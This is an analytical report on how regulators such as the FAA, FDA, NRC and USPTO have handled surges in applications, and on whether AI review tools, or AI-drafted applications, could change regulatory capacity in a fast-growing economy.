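Delegation adds capacity without adding to the regulator's staff. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, created in 2005, the agency authorises a company to do certain certification work. A unit of the company's own employees checks designs or parts and makes findings on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer can therefore expand the unit as its design work grows, just as Boeing can hire more of its own inspectors as its production grows. The FAA supervises the unit and can keep particular decisions for itself.

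The FAA already delegated heavily before ODA. In 2004, about 13,600 people and organisations performed 90 percent of its safety certification activities, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004). The 90 percent includes the work of doctors who examine pilots, so it is not the share of aircraft design work that was delegated. But about a decade later, one manufacturer was approving around 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

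If the FAA kept exactly a tenth of the work, delegation would multiply its capacity by ten. This is a one-off gain, and the FAA has already achieved much of it. To double capacity again with the same staff, it would have to halve its own share to 5 percent.

The work that remains with the FAA includes supervision. An audit of the programme, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, found that the agency had no comprehensive process for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODA holders. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reports that accident investigators criticised the FAA's insufficient guidance and supervision during the Boeing 787 battery's certification, which lacked a critical safety test.

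The 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, had much greater consequences for delegation. In both crashes, faulty sensor data triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing, and inquiries found that the agency had not fully understood the system.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit. Before delegating findings about a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act kept delegation but increased the FAA's share of the work. If that share rose from 10 percent to 20, for example, the same staff could oversee only half as many programmes. The FAA has since returned some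 work to manufacturers, such as Boeing's final aircraft checks.

### Do fees bring regulators too close to applicants?

Critics of user fees worry that a regulator will become reluctant to disappoint the companies that pay it. About half of the FDA's budget comes from fees, according to RAPS, and the agency negotiated with industry for more than a year over the terms of the next drug-fee law. It also consulted consumer groups, which raised concerns at an April 2026 meeting about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

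The fee structure guards against the simplest form of this problem, in which the FDA approves a weak application to increase its income. An applicant owes its fee before the FDA makes a decision, and the money goes into a common pool. Companies pay annual fees on approved products, but approving another drug doesn't raise the FDA's revenue target for the year.

The industry can still influence the renewal by bargaining over the size of the whole programme. The current draft agreement would reduce base revenue and provide for few new posts. Established companies may also have little reason to pay for a rapid increase in capacity. Established drug companies pay most of the annual drug fees, and reactor operators pay most of the NRC's, so both would help fund faster reviews for their competitors.

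The 737 MAX is stronger evidence for the objection, but it concerns delegation, where people paid by the applicant make the findings. Fees pay for government reviewers, who don't work for the company they are judging. The case for delegation is that it frees scarce FAA specialists for the work most important to safety. GAO called this the main strength of the FAA's programmes but criticised how the agency monitored them. According to AVweb, GAO found no systematic safety problem, though this was long before the 737 MAX crashes.

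### How fast has capacity grown?

The table summarises the available growth rates. They measure different things, and three of them cover only one year.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review, spending after inflation | 1998–2025 | 4.4 percent |
| FDA drug review, full-time-equivalent staff | 2024–2025 | 2.8 percent |
| FDA biosimilar programme, staff hours | 2020–2024 | 16 percent |
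| EASA, authorised posts | 2025–2026 | 2.2 percent |
| NRC, budget before inflation | 2025–2026 | 2.9 percent |

Biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, are the exception. Staff hours on the programme rose from about 265,000 to 483,000 in four years, an increase equivalent to about 105 full-time employees. The workload adjustment added no posts for biosimilars from 2021 to 2024, so the FDA must have found the staff in other ways, such as filling vacancies or moving people from other work. A small programme inside a large agency can grow like this for a while, but the whole agency cannot, because it has no other staff to draw on.

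The FDA's capacity has grown slowly partly because demand has grown slowly. Application fee income suggests that the agency received the equivalent of about 68 full-fee drug applications in 2025, and it expected about 66 in 2026. Its formula called for only 114 extra posts in 2024, equal to 2.3 percent of the programme's staff that year, and managers kept 72 of them, or 1.4 percent. Capacity therefore lagged a modest increase in work, but these figures do not show how fast a regulator could grow if it had plenty of money and faced an emergency.

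Training would then limit how fast the number of reviewers could grow. Suppose every experienced reviewer trains one newcomer at a time, and training takes two years. If nobody leaves, the number of experienced reviewers can double every two years, which is growth of 41 percent a year. If a third of the newcomers leave before they finish, growth falls to 29 percent. Both figures are far above anything in the table, but well below the 100 percent needed to keep up with applications that double every year.

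## What happened when applications surged?

Since 2001, applications have overwhelmed or threatened to overwhelm at least five American programmes, and none kept up by hiring alone. The FDA cleared most of a backlog of generic drug applications, but only after a new fee law, about 1,500 hires and four years. For e-cigarettes and small drones, regulators mostly reduced the number of cases they had to decide. More than half of the applications to build nuclear reactors ended without a licence.

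| Surge | Applications before | Applications at peak | Staff | Backlog | Wait | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | 307 in 2001 | 1,473 in 2014 | 134 in 2001, 201 in 2006, then about 1,500 hires in 2013–2016 | 2,866 in October 2012 | Median of about 31 months in 2012 | About four years after fees began |
| Patents | – | 630,000 forecast for 2027 | 8,599 examiners in 2024 | 837,928 in January 2025 | 18 months to a first response, forecast for 2027 | Under way since 2025 |
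| E-cigarettes | 233 applications from October 2019 to July 2020 | Nearly 6.7 million products by September 2020 | – | More than 2 million products a year later | Over a year for many products | Mostly by refusal |
| Commercial drones | None before the scheme began | 314 exemptions granted in May 2015, up from 34 in March | – | – | Up to 215 days | Two months to speed up, 17 months to a general rule |
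| Reactors | None before July 2007 | 12 in 2008 | 3,110 in 2004, 3,536 in 2007 | 18 filed and none decided at the end of 2009 | Median of 100 months for those licensed | Last licence in April 2018 |

A dash marks a measure without a comparable figure. The generic drug and patent figures are for fiscal years unless they give a month.

### Hiring more reviewers

A generic drug is a copy of an approved brand-name drug. Its manufacturer does not have to repeat the clinical trials, but must show that the copy has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way. Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, testified in *Implementation of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012 (GDUFA)* (2016) that the agency received 352 applications for generic drugs in 1990. It received 307 in 2001 and 793 in 2006. Over the same five years, its generic drug office grew from 134 positions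 to 201, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Review Process* (2008), by the health department's Office of Inspector General. Applications therefore grew by 21 percent a year and staff by 8 percent.

That gap could account for most of the backlog. If the office had only just kept up with applications in 2001, and each employee's output had stayed the same, about 840 applications would have been waiting at the end of 2006. Citeline's *Generic Review Times, Medicaid Rebates On 2007 HHS OIG Agenda* reports a backlog of about 1,000. The close match is partly luck, because new applications were only part of the work. In 2006 the FDA rejected 96 percent of applications at the first review, and companies then sent corrections. The office received 828 new applications that year and 4,174 sets of corrections on chemistry alone.

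Late applications spent much of their time waiting for review to begin. Federal law gave the FDA 180 days to respond. In a sample of late reviews, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that 69 percent had not started by the 180th day.

The median approval time fell by nearly two months between 2001 and 2006, to about 17 months, even as the backlog grew. But by March 2012 the median review took about 31 months and more than 2,500 applications were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*.

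Starting with its budget for 2008, the FDA asked every year for the power to charge generic drug companies fees. Congress agreed in July 2012. The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments raised about $300 million a year from fees on applications and factories, and in exchange the FDA accepted review deadlines like those for new drugs. Companies whose applications were already in the backlog also paid a one-off fee.

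At first the FDA collected fees faster than it could spend them. It took in $298 million in 2013 and spent $121 million, according to GAO's *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017). It hired 227 people in 2013, 562 in 2014, 387 in 2015 and 346 in 2016. Only 94 of them had left the FDA by the end of 2016, much better retention than the patent office's, although many had not been there long. Total spending on the programme grew by 23 percent a year between 2013 and 2016, before adjusting for inflation, which is faster than any of the growth rates for regulators given earlier.

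The FDA's budget grew much more slowly once the law had let the agency make up for years of underfunding. Fee income rose from $315 million in 2016 to $621 million in 2025, or about 8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

By the end of 2016, the FDA had acted on 92 percent of the old backlog, which included requests to change drugs it had already approved. It had approved 58 percent of the backlog and sent 12 percent back with a list of problems. Companies had withdrawn about 20 percent, so part of the recovery came from applicants giving up.

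Different measures of the wait moved in opposite directions during the recovery. Gaugh, of the generic drug industry's trade association, estimated that the median approval time would reach 48 months in 2015, its highest ever. This was partly because the FDA was clearing its backlog. Woodcock explained that any application from before October 2012 would count as taking at least 40 months if the FDA approved it in early 2016. But GAO found that the average first review had fallen from 26 months for applications filed in 2013 to about 14 months for those filed in 2015. The 14-month figure was too low because it left out 929 applications that had been filed since the law took effect and had waited at least 15 months without a first review.

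The programme's approval times are still long, with a median of 25.7 months in the last quarter of 2025, according to the FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report*. About 1,300 applications were pending with the agency, which issued 506 approvals, tentative approvals and rejections that quarter. Little's law implies that each round of review took roughly eight months, so much of the total came from repeated rounds and from the time companies took to fix their applications. Only 28 of the 158 full approvals came at the first attempt.

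More complete applications could therefore raise the number of approvals without more reviewers. Woodcock reported that a generic drug had historically needed about four rounds of review. If every application succeeded in the first round, and all rounds took equal work, the same staff could approve about four times as many drugs. For new drugs, the share of approvals that came in the first round fell from 36 percent in 1993 to 23 percent early on, then rose to 95 percent in 2015.

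### A backlog without a sudden surge

The US patent office's backlog grew much larger without a comparable jump in applications. Its stock of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report*. The increase averaged about 60,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what its examiners can handle in a year.

The number of first responses stayed flat from 2022 to 2024, according to USPTO's *Patent pendency goals*. Hiring had barely kept pace with departures for a decade. A small annual shortfall increased the backlog by 45 percent in just over four years.

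Recovery began in 2025. By 6 April 2026 the backlog was down to 776,995, and for the first time in nearly a decade the office was examining more applications in a fiscal year than it received (USPTO 2026). Zuhn (2026) reports that the office was also close to its goal of having almost no applications wait more than 36 months, and was exceeding its quality targets. But the backlog had been falling by only about 50,000 a year, and at that rate it would take another four years to return to its 2020 level.

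### Refusing incomplete applications in bulk

A court gave e-cigarette companies until 9 September 2020 to apply for permission to keep selling existing products. The FDA received 233 applications for new tobacco products between October 2019 and 21 July 2020, according to UCSF (2020). By the deadline, it had applications covering nearly 6.7 million products.

Companies could create huge numbers of applications by listing every product separately. One company submitted more than 4 million products at once, and some applications contained as many as 2 million files, according to the FDA. The first 4.8 million products the agency processed came from more than 230 companies.

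The FDA checks such applications in stages. It first refuses any that it cannot read or that lack contact details. It then refuses any that lack required documents, such as a list of ingredients or an environmental assessment. The rest get a scientific review. The first two checks take far less expert time than this review, and the FDA can reject every product in an application because of one missing document.

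On 9 August 2021, the FDA sent one company a single letter refusing about 4.5 million products for lack of an adequate environmental assessment. That was about two thirds of all the products submitted by the deadline. CStore Decisions' *PMTA Progress Update* (2021) had reported in late July that the agency had accepted 138,377 products for scientific review and refused 3,628 at that stage, an acceptance rate of 97 percent. After the August letter, the rate was 3 percent.

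By September 2021, the FDA had finished these checks for about 90 percent of the applications. But more than 2 million products were still pending, according to *Uncharted Territory* (Rossel, 2021). The agency had greatly reduced the backlog, even though it lacked the staff to review millions of products.

Refusing applications in bulk did not stop companies from filing. The FDA later reported decisions on more than 18 million products submitted after the deadline, nearly three times as many as before it. Bulk refusal can save reviewers time on applications that take little effort to produce, which could include many written by AI. It saves less time on complete but weak applications, because reviewers still have to read them.

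### Replacing individual review with a general rule

There were no suitable rules for commercial drones when companies began using them. In September 2014, the FAA started granting exemptions one at a time under a power Congress gave it in 2012. At first it reviewed each request in detail, which took up to 215 days, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

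The FAA then introduced a template. If a request closely resembled one the FAA had already granted, such as a plan to film in daylight, below 400 feet and within the operator's sight, contractors checked it against a list and FAA officials gave final approval. The number of exemptions rose from 34 in March 2015 to 314 in May. Gephardt Daily reports that in March the FAA also began issuing blanket flight permissions to exemption holders, so they did not have to request permission for each flight.

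This ninefold increase let the agency keep up with applications for about a year. The FAA had granted 1,162 exemptions by 12 August 2015 and more than 5,500 by the following July, an average of about 375 a month, only a fifth more than in May. Applications kept rising, and by 2016 the FAA was no longer meeting its goal of deciding each one within 120 days.

A general rule then removed the need for most exemptions. From 29 August 2016, anyone who followed set limits could fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds commercially (AINonline, 2016). Pilots had to pass a knowledge test, but the FAA no longer had to judge each business's plans. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 exemptions in total, so the agency granted very few after the rule took effect.

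The rule freed the FAA from routine cases but left it with harder ones, because operators still had to apply to exceed the limits, for example by flying over people or beyond their own sight. TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process* reports that the FAA received more than 1,000 such requests in the rule's first months and granted over 300. A later DOT Office of Inspector General audit found that the FAA had rejected 73 percent of requests for such operations. The FAA also had a large backlog of requests to fly in airspace used by crewed aircraft.

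The fast approvals weakened oversight. The FAA did not check whether exemption holders understood or met the conditions of their exemptions, and the DOT Office of Inspector General found some who flew without the required pilot's licence. One FAA office received reports that an operator was regularly flying at night, which its exemption did not allow, but passed them on only four months later, when an inspector asked about a complaint. Inspectors had little training on drones and often did not know where approved operators were flying.

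Reported drone sightings, mostly by pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. The increase shows that the need for supervision was growing while the FAA had little information to guide it. The figures include hobbyists' drones, so they don't establish that the exemptions made flying more dangerous.

### Standard designs and falling demand

The NRC had more warning than the other regulators because power companies told it they planned to apply for combined licences. In September 2007 it expected 20 applications for 31 reactors by about April 2009, according to GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007). The NRC received 18 applications for 28 reactors.

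The NRC prepared by increasing its staff from 3,110 in 2004 to 3,536 in 2007, or about 4.5 percent a year, and it planned to have about 4,000 by 2010. It also created an office for new reactors and planned to give about a third of its licensing work in 2008 to contractors.

The NRC also tried to avoid repeating reviews. If several companies chose the same reactor design, it would review the shared parts of their applications for one site and apply its conclusions to the others. Reviewers would still examine each site and any changes to the design.

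This capacity appeared to be enough. The NRC estimated that each of the first few reviews would take about 100,000 staff hours over 42 months. At that rate, eighteen simultaneous reviews would have needed about 340 people working 1,500 hours a year. The new office planned to have 500 people, who would also have to review the designs. In September 2009 the NRC's chairman said that the agency had adequate staff, according to The Electricity Forum's *NRC ready for reactor reviews*.

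The reviews still took much longer than planned. The NRC issued the first licence, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, after 46 months and the second after 48. The other six took between six and a half and nine and a half years, according to dates in NRC records and *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*. Three of those six used the same design as Vogtle, so a shared design did not guarantee a quick decision.

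Applications were more likely to lead to licences if the NRC had already certified the reactor design. Six of the eight applications that used one of the two designs certified by 2007 led to licences, compared with two of the ten that used other designs. Companies with firmer plans may have preferred certified designs, so certification may not explain the whole difference. But companies withdrew all four applications that used one uncertified French design, at least two of them after its design review was suspended, according to the Department of Energy's *Quarterly Nuclear Deployment Scorecard* (2015).

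Applicants caused some of the delay. By May 2009, three reviews were on hold while the companies decided which technology to use, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Power Deployment Scorecard* (2009). The NRC reported at the end of that year that some applicants had struggled to meet its schedules. By October 2015 it had licensed three of the 18 projects and was reviewing six, while the other nine were suspended.

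Falling demand eventually relieved the NRC of much of the work. Companies withdrew eight applications and suspended two, according to the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors*. Of the eight applicants that received licences, three later asked the agency to cancel them. After June 2009, the NRC received no new combined licence application until March 2020. The American Nuclear Society reported that the agency was cutting its budget by the time it finished the last reviews, so the capacity it had built for the surge was shrinking before another surge arrived.

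### Which responses raised capacity?

| Response | Where regulators used it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Generic drugs, reactors | More reviewers |
| Contractors and templates | Drones | More people and fewer staff hours per exemption |
| Standard designs | Reactors | Less repeated work on each application |
| Bulk refusal | E-cigarettes | Fewer applications needing a full review |
| General rule | Drones | Most operators no longer had to apply |
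| Waiting for demand to fall | Reactors | Fewer applications |

The first three responses raise approval capacity, though the gain from the FAA's template lasted only about a year. Bulk refusal reduces the workload without approving any applications.

Under a general rule, unlike exemptions, the regulator does not have to make a decision for each new user. The FAA's general rule for drones came into force nearly two years after the first exemption. After that, ten times as many ordinary operators would not have needed ten times as many exemptions. The FAA still had to do inspection and enforcement, which grow with the number of drones in use.

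Regulators cannot use this approach for every product. General rules suit repeated uses of a familiar technology better than the first approval of a new one. Small drones flying in similar ways under similar limits pose mostly similar risks, so the FAA could apply much of what it learned from one operator's exemption to the next. New drugs have much less in common, and a mistake with a reactor could do far more harm than one with a small drone.

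### How far does this evidence extend?

The next table compares the growth of each surge with an economy in which applications double every year.

| Surge | Period | Observed growth | Growth if applications doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug applications | 2001–2006 | 2.6-fold, or 21 percent a year | 32-fold |
| Generic drug applications | 2001–2014 | 4.8-fold, or 13 percent a year | About 8,000-fold |
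| Patent applications | 2027–2031, forecast | About 2 percent a year | 16-fold |
| Drone exemptions granted | First and second years | More than 3-fold in a year | 2-fold |
| Reactor applications | 2007–2008 | 5 to 12, or 140 percent | 2-fold |
| E-cigarette products | 2020 | One-off jump | – |

The generic drug programme has the fastest growth in this table that lasted more than two years. Even its biggest single-year increase was only 52 percent, from 968 applications in 2013 to 1,473 in 2014, and the number fell to 545 the year after. Applications for drones and reactors briefly grew faster than an economy doubling every year, but both started from nothing. The reactor figure also exaggerates the growth, because all five of the 2007 applications arrived in the second half of that year. There was only one reactor application in 2009.

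E-cigarette applications have no meaningful annual growth rate because the deadline brought years of existing products to the FDA at once, and the agency counted applications before the deadline but products after it. Comparing the two counts directly gives a 29,000-fold increase, which is a very poor measure of the industry's growth or the work involved.

Other differences make the five cases hard to compare. The drone figures count exemptions granted, because the audit does not give monthly applications. The generic drug staff figures cover one office before 2012 and a wider programme after that. Official counts also differ, with GAO reporting about 1,600 generic drug applications for 2014 and the FDA reporting 1,473. These differences don't change the broad picture, but small gaps between the growth rates mean little.

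Legal changes also caused or shaped several of the surges. A court set the e-cigarette deadline, Congress created the drone exemptions, and a 2005 law offered subsidies for new reactors. Such a surge can end once companies have filed the applications they were holding back. In a fast-growing economy, applications would rise every year, so waiting for demand to fall would work only if growth stopped.

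The generic drug recovery shows how slow the hiring response can be. The FDA took more than nine years to clear most of the backlog, counting from the start of the first budget year for which it sought fees. An industry doubling every year would grow more than 500-fold in that time. Political urgency could shorten the process, but the FDA would still have to hire and train people after Congress agreed.

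The FDA's spending grew 23 percent a year from 2013 to 2016. Even a regulator that could sustain that pace would fall far behind applications that doubled every year. If its capacity grew as fast as its spending and every approval was inside the growth loop, the wait would lengthen to about six years, by the earlier formula for limited capacity. That wait would hold the industry's growth to 23 percent a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth.

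## Can AI tools make regulators review faster?

AI tools can probably save reviewers a lot of time, but no regulator seems to have published a measurement of how much. The FDA, the NRC and the US patent office all use such tools, but people still make the decisions. As long as people must do a fixed part of every review, even tools that do the rest instantly would raise approval capacity only once. Applicants can also use AI to write more and longer applications.

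### Tools in use in late 2026

| Agency | Tool | Task | Who decides | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Elsa, launched in June 2025 | Searches and summarises documents, helps review trial plans, suggests inspection targets | FDA reviewers and officials | None published |
| NRC | SimplifAI, delivered in 2025 | Finds and drafts text from selected documents | NRC staff and commissioners | None published |
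| Patent office | Automated search pilot, begun in October 2025 | Lists earlier documents relevant to an application | Patent examiners | None published |

When the FDA announced Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, it said it was already using the tool to speed up reviews of trial plans and shorten scientific evaluations, according to Reuters' *US FDA launches AI tool to reduce time taken for scientific reviews* (2025). RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa* reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said Elsa's models are not trained on data from the medical industry. This protects trade secrets, but it means the models don't learn from the applications the FDA has already reviewed.

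In July 2025, CNN reported that some FDA employees had seen Elsa cite nonexistent studies and misrepresent real research. Makary replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was optional. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do.

In December 2025, the FDA announced agent tools, which can carry out several steps of a task, for work including pre-approval reviews. Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026, together with a data platform called HALO. Reviewers previously had to supply the chatbot with data, but Elsa now works directly on the agency's data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the FDA's leaders has made the pace of further adoption uncertain.

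Comparing review times before and after Elsa's launch would not show its effect, because the FDA lost many employees at about the same time. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa* reports that the agency laid off 3,500 people in April 2025, including some involved in drug review. That was almost a fifth of its 2023 workforce. If all employees had been doing equal amounts of work, those who remained would have needed to do 23 percent more to keep up, so Elsa could have saved a lot of time without making any review faster.

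The NRC has been more cautious. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes how staff use SimplifAI when a company asks to run an existing reactor at higher power. Project managers and technical reviewers have separate versions, both of which use selected documents and prewritten prompts so that staff can trace where an answer came from. The NRC states that AI does not replace professional judgement or legal interpretation. It planned to extend AI during 2026 to licensing, inspections and checks of whether applications are complete. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, the agency's chief data officer said in March that going too fast would have set it back.

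The patent office's new search tool runs before the office assigns an examiner and gives the applicant a list of up to ten relevant documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025). An applicant who sees that someone else had the idea first can narrow the application or drop it, which would save the examiner time. But S&P Global (2025) found that some patent attorneys worried about a loss of transparency.

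Few applicants have asked to join the pilot. By 16 April 2026 the patent office had received 169 requests and granted 76, although it had originally aimed for about 1,600 applications. It then waived the fee, doubled the target and extended the deadline to June, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art pilot* (2026). The office receives roughly 300,000 applications in six months, so the pilot cannot explain the recent fall in the office's backlog. Examiners also have older AI search tools, whose effect on the backlog is harder to rule out.

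### How much capacity can partial automation add?

Suppose a tool speeds up part of the work. If p is the share of review hours it affects, and it makes that work s times faster, the hours per application fall to (1 − p) + p/s of what they were. With the same staff, capacity is therefore multiplied by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up part of a computation. Each gain in the table happens only once, so it only postpones the date when applications overtake capacity. If applications doubled every year and capacity otherwise grew 5 percent a year, even a tenfold gain would postpone that date by less than four years.

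| Share of hours the tool affects | Capacity if that work is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 percent | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90 percent | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Once a tool is reasonably fast, the share of review hours it speeds up matters much more than how fast it is. A tool that makes 90 percent of the work twice as fast adds less capacity than one that makes 60 percent of it ten times as fast, but making the first tool faster could add far more capacity than making the second one faster.

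Time spent checking an AI tool's work reduces the time it saves. Suppose Elsa could instantly do 60 percent of a review, but checking that part took a reviewer a third of the time it used to take to do. Review capacity would then rise to 1.7 times its original level, instead of 2.5 times without checking. False citations add to the checking time because a reviewer who has seen a few must look up all the others.

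The formula also has to include all the work that grows with the number of applications. At the FDA's main drug centre, direct review takes 38 percent of the drug programme's hours. If AI tools did 60 percent of that review instantly, they would save 23 percent of the programme's total hours. Capacity would rise to only 1.3 times its current level if the other work grew in line with applications.

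The largest specific estimate for reactors is in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), which estimates that a proposed AI system could cut NRC review time by 65 percent and labour by up to 77 percent. A 77 percent cut in labour would multiply capacity by 4.3, which would postpone the cap by 2.3 years at the same growth rates. But this is a projection for a system the NRC would still have to adopt, so it is much weaker evidence than hours recorded on real applications.

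### When could the human share keep shrinking?

AI would keep speeding up reviews if people did a smaller share of the work each year. If applications doubled annually and the number of reviewers grew by 5 percent, human hours per application would have to fall by about 47 percent a year to keep up. An examiner who spends 20 hours on a patent application today could spend only 48 minutes on one after five years, and two minutes after ten.

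Better models could take over more tasks, but someone would still have to decide how much of their work to trust. If a person must read and sign every decision, the staff time per review can't fall below the time needed to do that. Cutting a review from 20 hours of staff time to a one-hour final check would raise capacity twentyfold. After that, only faster checks or more people could raise it further.

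In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier expect regulatory review to change if AI becomes as capable as skilled people at most tasks. In one of their examples, several AI agents examine regulations, case law and outside data, and an official approves or rejects their combined recommendation. They also expect many civil servants to supervise fleets of agents. An official would still decide each case in the first arrangement but might not in the second, because a supervisor could set the rules and investigate only unusual cases.

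Supervisors could check a random sample of AI decisions. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. They need about the same sample size whether the AI has decided ten thousand cases or ten million, so human work need not grow with the number of applications.

This would suit routine decisions better than reactor approvals. To show in the same way that the error rate is below one in 10,000, supervisors would need to check about 30,000 decisions without finding an error, and there are far fewer reactor applications than that. A random sample can also miss a weakness that an applicant has learned to exploit, since the applicant chooses which cases to submit.

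Bullock and colleagues add that people must be able to inspect AI decisions, that someone must be accountable for them, and that the system must respond to changing needs. Where laws now require officials to make particular findings, legislatures would have to decide whether supervising an AI system is enough. The share of review work that people must still do therefore depends partly on how reliable AI is and partly on what it can legally decide.

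### Applications written with AI

Companies can automate their own paperwork sooner, because drafting a document doesn't require a change in the law. The US Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and the start-up Everstar tested a tool that turns a reactor's safety analysis into text for an NRC licence application. The tool did in one day what usually takes weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that a near-term priority is a second tool to record and resolve discrepancies, so the team evidently expects the drafts to need careful checking.

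If AI drafting tools made applications much cheaper to prepare, more companies could afford to apply, and the NRC could have many more applications to review. TerraPower's staff spent more than six times as many hours on the Kemmerer application as NRC staff spent on any of the earlier combined-licence projects. But some of TerraPower's time went into engineering, which a drafting tool does not replace.

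Longer applications also use up capacity. If the number of applications doubled and each took 50 percent longer to review, the workload would triple. That would more than cancel a 2.5-fold gain from the regulator's own tools.

American courts offer some evidence of what happens when writing gets easier. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers had long accounted for about 11 percent of cases, but their share reached 16.8 percent in 2025. An AI detector flagged 18 percent of sampled complaints from early 2026, up from 1 percent in 2023. It flagged only one complaint in 800 from before capable chatbots became available.

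The courts' workload rose more than the number of cases. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed constant, the change in shares would mean 63 percent more cases without lawyers and 7 percent more cases in total. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of documents and other entries that cases without lawyers generated in their first 180 days had risen 158 percent above the earlier average, and these cases were not finishing any faster.

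Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused this, since everyone got access to the same tools at once, leaving no comparison group. But the pattern across types of case fits that explanation. The increase was concentrated in cases that depend on a well-organised account of the facts, such as consumer credit disputes, and was absent from patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. Applications for new drugs and reactors are more like the patent and securities cases, while simple applications that closely resemble one another, like those for e-cigarettes, are more like the consumer credit disputes.

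The effect also appears outside courts. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions of AI causing a surge in demand on public services, including planning objections and requests for official records. Many of the cases rely on what public bodies or observers believed was causing the surge, so they are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of how large it is.

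### Could applications overwhelm regulators?

Sam Hammond, chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation and a co-author of Bullock's paper, thinks AI tools could speed up reviews. In an interview on Center for Humane Technology's podcast, *The Narrow Path*, he argues that businesses and individuals are adopting AI much faster than governments. If everyone had an AI lawyer, people could sue one another constantly, and the courts could not cope without some form of AI judge. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. Enough requests would have the same effect even if they were all legitimate.

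Hammond applies the argument to drug approval too. AI scientists might compress a century of discovery into a decade, but federal law would still require lengthy human trials. He therefore thinks giving FDA officials an AI assistant would not be enough, and Congress would have to change the approval process. If Congress doesn't, he expects private alternatives to replace some public functions, much as Uber displaced licensed taxis.

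The argument is more convincing for courts than for product regulators, at least for now. A chatbot can help someone write a complaint in an afternoon, but it cannot supply honest clinical trial results or fly a prototype for 150 hours. A drug company also has to pay a fee of several million dollars to apply. Regulators can refuse incomplete applications in bulk, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes, whereas federal courts generally cannot decline to hear cases.

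These barriers would be weaker in an economy with explosive growth. If AI and robots could design products, build prototypes and run experiments cheaply, companies could file many more complete and well-supported applications, and richer companies could afford more fees. A regulator could not refuse these applications for missing documents, so the limit on approvals would be how fast it could evaluate them.

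Schmitz and colleagues warned that governments are likely to respond by adding fees and other barriers to applying instead of adding capacity, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. Barriers would shorten the queue, but they would not raise the number of approvals, and could reduce it if they kept out small companies with good products.

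### What happened when programmers used AI

Software companies have already had to deal with faster production and limited review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

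Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though AI may not have caused all of that increase. He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The company's total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5.

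The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a human review with written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. These figures imply that the number of such reviews grew by a factor of about 1.7, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. AI thus did little to increase the number of careful reviews per person, and most of the extra capacity came from automated review and approvals without comment.

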